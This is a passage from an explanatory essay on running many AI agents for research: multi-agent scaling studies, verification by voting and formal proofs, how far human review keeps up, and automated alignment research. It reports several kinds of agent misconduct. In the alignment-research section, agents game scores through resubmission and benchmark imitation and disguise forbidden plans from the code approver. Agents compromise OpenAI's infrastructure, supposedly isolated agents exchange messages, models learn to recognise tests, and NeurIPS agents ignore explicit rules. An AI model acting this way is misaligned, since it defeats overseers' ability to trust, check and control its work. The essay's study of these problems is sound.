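With a correlation of 0.3, eight answers are worth 2.6 independent votes, and a thousand are worth only 3.3. The three forecasting models, with a correlation of 0.77, are worth about 1.2. The paper also describes giving copies different strategies for competition mathematics, such as starting with small cases or working backwards. This resembles the old advice to use different methods, but it did not solve the problem.

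### One agent or several

Splitting work among AI instances also means deciding who should direct the workers and how much they should talk to each other, as the engineers at Langley had to. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares ways of organizing agents, which are AI instances that can use tools such as web search and react to the results. In a centrally directed group, one agent split up the task, gave parts to the others and checked what came back. In an independent group, the agents worked alone and the system joined their outputs. Other groups debated, either with or without a central director.

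They tested 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement. Groups and single agents had the same total budget, so each agent in a group could do less work. The table shows how two of the arrangements changed the success rate relative to one agent:

| Task | One agent's success rate | Centrally directed group | Independent group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | +0.2% | −35% |
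| Office tasks | 62.9% | −1.2% | −11% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −3.1% | −14.9% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | −19.2% | +1.7% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −50.3% | −70.0% |

In financial analysis, one agent could read regulatory news while another read company filings and a third studied operations. The director then combined their findings, and the success rate rose from 34.9 to 63.1 percent. In Minecraft, an agent had to find a recipe, arrange the materials and make the object, in that order. A single agent could do this in three turns. A group assigned one agent to look up the recipe, another to check materials that all of them could already see, and a third to make the object. The group used much of its budget on messages.

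Dividing the work succeeded on the million-move puzzle, although it was just as sequential. Each instance received the complete position and an exact rule for the next move, so it did not need to communicate with the others. The system also generated about three answers per move, whereas the Minecraft groups had to fit all their work and messages into a single agent's budget.

Central direction did better than independent work on five of the six tasks. But nobody compared the independent groups' answers or took a vote on them, so this did not test duplicate computation. The software and command-line tasks had only 20 problems each, so small differences there mean little. Groups did 0.3 percent worse than single agents, averaged over all the tasks and group arrangements.

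The paper also estimates that independent groups amplified errors by a factor of 17.2 and centrally directed groups by 4.4. These figures come from analyzing the text the agents produced while working. They greatly overstate the effect on final answers, since groups failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents. The amplification figures did not help predict success once the researchers accounted for their other measures.

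Extra agents generally stopped helping once a single agent succeeded more than about 45 percent of the time. The newest models in the study were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. Later models succeed at more tasks on their own, so they may gain less from working in groups, unless people give them harder tasks.

Several comparisons from 2026 also found that groups had little advantage over a single agent with an equal budget. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) found that single agents did as well as groups or better on questions that require several linked facts. They argue that a message between agents can lose information but can't add any that the first agent lacked. They expect groups to catch up when there is too much material for one agent to use well.

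*Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) tested a team with a planner, a worker and a checker. The team scored 1.5 percentage points higher than a single agent, a difference that could easily have been chance. When the team got two to three times as much processing, it only tied with the single agent. *PACE* (2026) pooled results from eight studies that compared groups with repeated answers or with a single system on the same budget. Groups did no better in 352 of 474 comparisons.

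There are exceptions. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) found that debate beat repeated answers by 1.3 percentage points on a broad set of multiple-choice questions, using a similar amount of compute. A system that combined answers from several models beat repeated answers by 2.7 points.

A group may also be worth using because it finishes sooner, even if it is no more accurate. But coordination adds work. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) measured how much text each agent had to process when agents built web applications together. The amount was lowest with about eight agents and rose again in larger groups. The paper did not measure whether larger groups wrote better software.

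### Which checks carry over

The strongest checks in the computing offices, such as the difference test and identities, did not rely on two workers agreeing. Many AI tasks allow similar tests. A short program can replay a Towers of Hanoi solution and check that each move is legal and that the disks finish on the third peg. It would catch an illegal move even if every instance had voted for it. Whoever writes the test should not rely on the answer it will check, because an instance that misunderstands a task may build the same mistake into both its software and its test.

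A different method is still a useful check if it reaches the answer through different intermediate results, as Sang's two calculations did. For example, one instance could solve an equation with algebra while another searches for the solution numerically. Just telling a copy to think differently is a much weaker check, because the copy may make the same wrong assumption.

A different model helps most when it makes different errors. The low correlation between leading and open-weight judges makes such a pair attractive, but *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that more independent judges did not always produce a more accurate majority. A less accurate model may therefore be more useful for raising disagreements than for voting on the answer. Somebody then has to settle each disagreement, as at the *Nautical Almanac*.

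Using a model to grade other models has a similar weakness. Kim, Garg and colleagues treated one model's answers as the answer key and found that it scored less accurate models too high, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It also marked down more accurate models for correct answers that differed from its own. Althoubi tried giving more weight to answers in which a model appeared more confident, but none of the 280 combinations of method, model and question set reliably beat a simple vote.

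*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) shows mathematically that even a very large committee still makes some errors if its members tend to fail together. But a planner can choose how large a majority to require, and it makes sense to require more than half the votes when accepting a wrong answer is much worse than rejecting a right one.

Agreement among instances is even weaker evidence when they can see each other's answers. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt 2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organizations, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been exchanging messages. The case resembles that of the almanac computers who copied from each other.

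A formal proof removes the need for instances to agree. An instance writes the proof in a language with exact rules, and a proof-checking program accepts it only if every step follows. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes this kind of certification from the voting in the million-move experiment, which only makes an error unlikely. A sound checker would reject a false step even if a thousand copies had accepted it.

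Proofs also make it easier to split up work, because the checker can test each part separately. *WybeCoder* (2026) had agents write programs along with proofs that the programs met their specifications. When it divided the proofs into smaller goals, a single attempt could use about 1,200 calls to GPT-5 before it was better to start a second attempt. Agents that worked through the problem in sequence reached that point after about 22 calls.

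The checker can only confirm the statement it receives. If someone specifies that a sorting program must return a list in ascending order, but forgets to say that the list must contain the original numbers, a program that always returns an empty list will pass. The mistake is in the specification, like a wrong formula on one of Blanch's worksheets, so a person who knows what the program is for has to find it.

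## Human planning and review when AI instances do research

Finding a mistake in a specification takes a person's time, and AI companies now run far more agents than their staff could follow individually. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports on a September 2026 post by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Anthropic said about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform in August.

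Anthropic also said Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Leads" means Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude had not reached the next level, at which no person takes part, in any area Anthropic measured. These are the company's own figures, and it used its own models to rate the work.

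People read only a small part of what the agents do. An automated monitor examines every action before an agent takes it, and a second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review. About 50 of those, or one in 2,000, reach a person. The researchers who start the agents presumably look at the results too, but Anthropic gives no figure for that.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, the company's agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of its research staff. The New York office had about 37 human computers per mathematician at its peak, and perhaps three after the relief workers left, so OpenAI's ratio is closer to that of the small wartime office. But an agent can write more in an hour than a person can read, so the ratio of hours understates how much work people have to direct and check.

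The newest outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the assessment's main estimate is that Anthropic's models have been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Employees using the company's best internal model said AI made them about 12 times as productive.

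These two figures are compatible if AI speeds up only part of the work. If AI did 55 percent of a project 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the whole project would finish about twice as fast. The unchanged part could include planning, review and waiting for experiments to run. The employees may also have overestimated their own gains. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress.

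*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyzes the test scores, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Outsiders can't check the reasoning because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

### A known test instead of a known procedure

De Prony's mathematicians knew how to calculate a logarithm before they hired anyone to do it. Researchers often don't know which method will work, but they may know how to recognize success. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether that is enough for automated researchers to reduce alignment failures. An alignment failure is behavior that a model's developers do not want, such as stating something the model has reason to know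 is false or giving in to a user's mistaken belief.

The researchers chose ten failures and defined each as a specific behavior. For each, they picked a small model to fix and three to five benchmarks, or standard scored tests. They did not say how to fix the failure. Five agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the small model for about 30 minutes and sent it to a separate program for scoring.

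The score on each benchmark was the share of the gap between the original model's result and a perfect one that training had closed. For example, raising a result from 40 to 70 percent closed half the gap. The program combined the scores with a geometric mean, which multiplies them together and then takes a root. Scores of 90, 60 and 0 percent have an ordinary average of 50 percent but a geometric mean of 0, so an agent could not succeed by neglecting one benchmark. The program also rejected any method that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

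The researchers kept one more benchmark hidden from the agents. For all ten failures, the leading method also beat the original model on that benchmark. The methods selected for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 people who had published on these failures each had up to eight hours to write down an idea. Their ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. The people never saw a score and could not revise their ideas, while the agents tried about 150 methods per failure. Picking the best of so many methods also exaggerates the agents' result. If all 150 methods had a true score of 20 points and their measured scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best would be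 expected to score about 25.

So agents can work without a known procedure when people can supply a good test. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) examined what happens without such a test. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave agents six days and $3,000 worth of model use to answer each. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the results as they would any other submission.

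The agents did all the engineering without help. The authors rejected both of the agents' papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed directions much like the authors' own, but they tested them on small datasets, some artificial, and presented the failure to find an effect as a discovery. The authors complained that the conclusions did not follow from the evidence.

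Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already settled on their own approach. The agents used Opus 4.8, though a repeat of one paper with GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly all the same problems. Newer models may do better, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some. The grades still show how much the agents in the alignment experiment depended on the people who had built the benchmarks.

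### Checks that cost more than the work

Checking a table entry with fourth differences took four subtractions, no matter how hard the entry was to calculate. Research can take much longer to check than to produce. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* says OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, and that most results took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing time.

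A mathematician who refereed one manuscript every two weeks would need about 29 years to get through them all. Two weeks is optimistic for the most important ones. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* says experts usually need months or years to accept a major result. The mathematicians who advised OpenAI on the release had not endorsed the findings.

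Machine-checked proofs greatly reduce this work, because a person only has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem, and the statement is usually far shorter than the proof. Many of the manuscripts come with a formal proof in the language Lean. OpenAI warned that the others could contain mistakes. Two months earlier, it had released solutions to ten old problems, all with Lean proofs. Quartz (2026) notes that those files contained none of the placeholders that mark a missing step.

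Most research has no equivalent of Lean, and even expert opinion is a rough check. When NeurIPS sent the same papers to two committees, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, according to Kirgis and colleagues. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the conference had repeated the review.

Software companies already have more AI-written work than people can read. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* followed a company that had adopted a mandate to double output. Its developers submit pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code, and normally a colleague reads each one before it goes in. As AI came to write about 90 percent of them, their number grew 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing grew only 1.5 times. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) also reports that the share with any human review fell from 89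 to 68 percent. If these figures cover the same periods, every 100 early pull requests became:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Read by at least one person | 89 | 211 |
| Read by nobody | 11 | 99 |

People were reviewing more than twice as many changes, but the number that no person read had grown ninefold. AI reviewers covered some of the gap, and their share rose from about 19 to 84 percent. The changes that people did read were not getting easier, and those written by AI took about 20 percent longer than others to go from first human review to approval. Skipping human review may still have done little harm if the skipped changes were simple.

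Public code shows a weaker version of the same trend. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects from 224 organizations and found that people reviewed about 80 percent of changes that showed no sign of AI. The typical gap in review rates between these and AI-written changes was 8 percentage points, but it disappeared after adjusting for how much each contributor had submitted. Among contributors the paper calls fleet operators, the human review rate fell below 30 percent. It was already only about 50 percent in early 2024, before such agents were in use, so they cannot account for the whole difference.

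### Workers who can plan their own steps

An AI agent can work out its own steps, which removes most of the planning that limited the New York office, where Blanch's planners had to write down every multiplication. OpenAI says its agents can now do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days.

If agents needed only a goal, a few people could direct a huge amount of work. Anthropic has described a future in which people still set the direction but 100-person companies do the work of far larger ones. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* puts those larger organizations at 100,000 people, while gentic.news puts them at more than 10,000. Each person would therefore direct at least 100 people's worth of work, and possibly 1,000.

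OpenAI's data suggest that its staff could not do this yet. Over six months, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Suppose agents take six hours per task, half of the tasks need 30 minutes of help, and someone spends 15 minutes reading each result. Each task then takes an average of half an hour of human time, so one person can keep 12 agents busy but has no time left to think of new tasks. Blanch's mathematicians each managed three times as many human computers, because one worksheet could be used for thousands of entries.

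The ratio would improve quickly if agents needed less help. If they needed intervention on one task in ten instead of one in two, the same person could keep 20 agents busy. Reading the results would then take up most of that person's time, and only shorter or less frequent reviews would raise the number of agents much further.

The agents in the NeurIPS experiment also managed their time badly. They ended with more than half of their model budget unspent and hours left, although the papers had not met their own standard for success. They ignored explicit rules about how long to explore and how long the paper could be.

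Much of the acceleration METR found at Anthropic came from people using models as research assistants, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who read METR's report as concluding that AI can't yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model.

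### Agents that aim at the score

The Mathematical Tables Project's adders earned relief wages, so they gained nothing by making a wrong sum look right. The almanac's computers could gain from it because Maskelyne paid them for finished work, and two of them copied. An AI agent whose task is to raise a score has a similar incentive to theirs.

Chen and colleagues had a model search the records of all 1,601 methods for cheating, and it confirmed 39 cases, or 2.4 percent. In 26 of them, the agent resubmitted the same method to get a higher score by chance. One agent reasoned that "it's just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Ten agents built training data that imitated a benchmark, and eight tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the program that approved their code. A few agents did more than one of these.

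Hardly any of it worked. One lucky repeat reached the top three for its failure, and none of the 39 became a reported method in the paper. The agents never saw the test questions, and the operating system blocked their access to the hidden benchmark. Each agent also had to describe its method in writing before it saw the score, so it could not invent a better justification afterward.

This is encouraging for research with a well-protected test. But the 2.4 percent counts only the cheating the monitor recognized, and both the agents and the model that confirmed the cases were Opus 4.8. If copies of a model tend to miss the same problems, some cheating may have looked acceptable to both. The paper adds that its agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection.

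A human computer could also do little damage beyond a worksheet. On July 20, 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service it used to run training. It restored the service with much tighter restrictions, and teams had to rearrange their work around them. People who supervise agents therefore have to spend planning time on limiting what the agents can reach, which Blanch never had to do.

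### Handing over the planning

Planning research involves deciding which questions are worth asking and when to give up on finding an answer, as well as choosing a method for a given goal.

People added surprisingly little to the choice of methods in the alignment experiment. The 30 runs that started from a human idea did about as well as the 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. However, all the agents had read the same survey of earlier human research, and people had chosen the failures and benchmarks for both groups.

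Anthropic has also compared how well models and people choose the next step in a research session. According to gentic.news, the best model chose better than the person 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. If these results hold up, researchers could leave many everyday decisions to the model.

A research project can fail even when each step seems sensible. The agents in the NeurIPS experiment often abandoned small ideas that failed, but they dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course after that. They asked AI reviewers for criticism dozens of times and never received an acceptance. The reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human authors later found, but the agents added caveats to the paper when they should have started again. More criticism would therefore probably not have saved it.

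OpenAI says people still set its research priorities and judge which results to pursue. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the text its agents produced, but this share is weak evidence about who does the planning, because a plan is much shorter than the code that carries it out. Similarly, Blanch's planners wrote very few of the numbers in the tables they planned.

Letting AI agents choose the research questions would also require some way to reward unexpected observations. Leavitt's observation that brighter variable stars have longer periods was not part of her assigned measurements. An agent scored only on five fixed benchmarks gets no credit for noticing a problem outside them.

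### When a wrong alignment result looks right

These difficulties matter most in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. The New York office could compare its logarithms with Thompson's, but alignment researchers have no independent table of how a model will behave in every situation its users will put it in, so they have to infer this from tests.

A training method can pass those tests and still fail later, because the model may have learned to recognize tests and behave well only during them. For this reason, Chen and colleagues rejected methods that made their larger models more aware of being evaluated. They did not check whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. There are also no benchmarks for failures that nobody has thought of.

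Rare failures are hard to find even with a good benchmark. If a model does something dangerous in one conversation out of 10,000, a test of 1,000 conversations will miss it about 90 percent of the time. To be 95 percent confident that the rate is below one in 10,000, researchers need about 30,000 conversations without a failure. They need that many for each method they compare.

Testing also takes longer when the failure appears only during long tasks. In the experiment, 30 minutes of training was enough to try a method, so the agents could try hundreds. If each trial took two days, an agent would finish only one in the 48 hours it had. The paper warns that alignment could therefore improve more slowly than general ability, for which feedback is easier to get.

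The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8, from before most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the agent raised the early model's score on a simulated audit to 65 percent, using only about 2,400 training examples. The version Anthropic released scored 72 percent. But the agent had been optimizing for the same kind of audit, which covered only the ten failures. Anthropic's full training may have prevented other problems that the audit did not measure, so the two models could be much less alike than their scores suggest.

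The paper examines failures with benchmarks partly for safety reasons. It cites an argument by Bowkis and others that automated research is dangerous where success depends on human judgment, because people may accept an agent's mistakes without noticing them, even when the agent isn't deceiving anyone. The two NeurIPS papers failed because their graders had spent months on the same questions. A hurried reader might have missed some of the faults.

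Agents can take over some of the review. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that models could reproduce the results of about 20 percent of the published studies in one benchmark in 2024, and had practically mastered it fifteen months later. Rerunning a study can expose a wrong number or missing data, but not whether an accurate number supports the conclusion. Conclusions that didn't follow from accurate numbers were one of the main complaints about the NeurIPS papers.

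Researchers can also test the reviewers, much as Marcie Smith at Ames tested her procedure on a case with a known answer. In AI control research, they run a monitoring system against models that simulate deliberate misbehavior and see how much it catches. This gives a detection rate for the kinds of misbehavior they thought to simulate, but the rate for other kinds could be much lower. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) want companies to track whether oversight is keeping up as agents do more of the research.

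Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for methods, and people then refine the best ones. The benchmarks deserve a large share of the human time because every agent working on a failure relies on them. If a benchmark for deception rewarded vague answers as well as honest ones, all 150 methods would drift toward vagueness while their scores kept rising. An expert might notice this in the winning model's answers, but reading the benchmark before the agents started would have prevented the wasted search.
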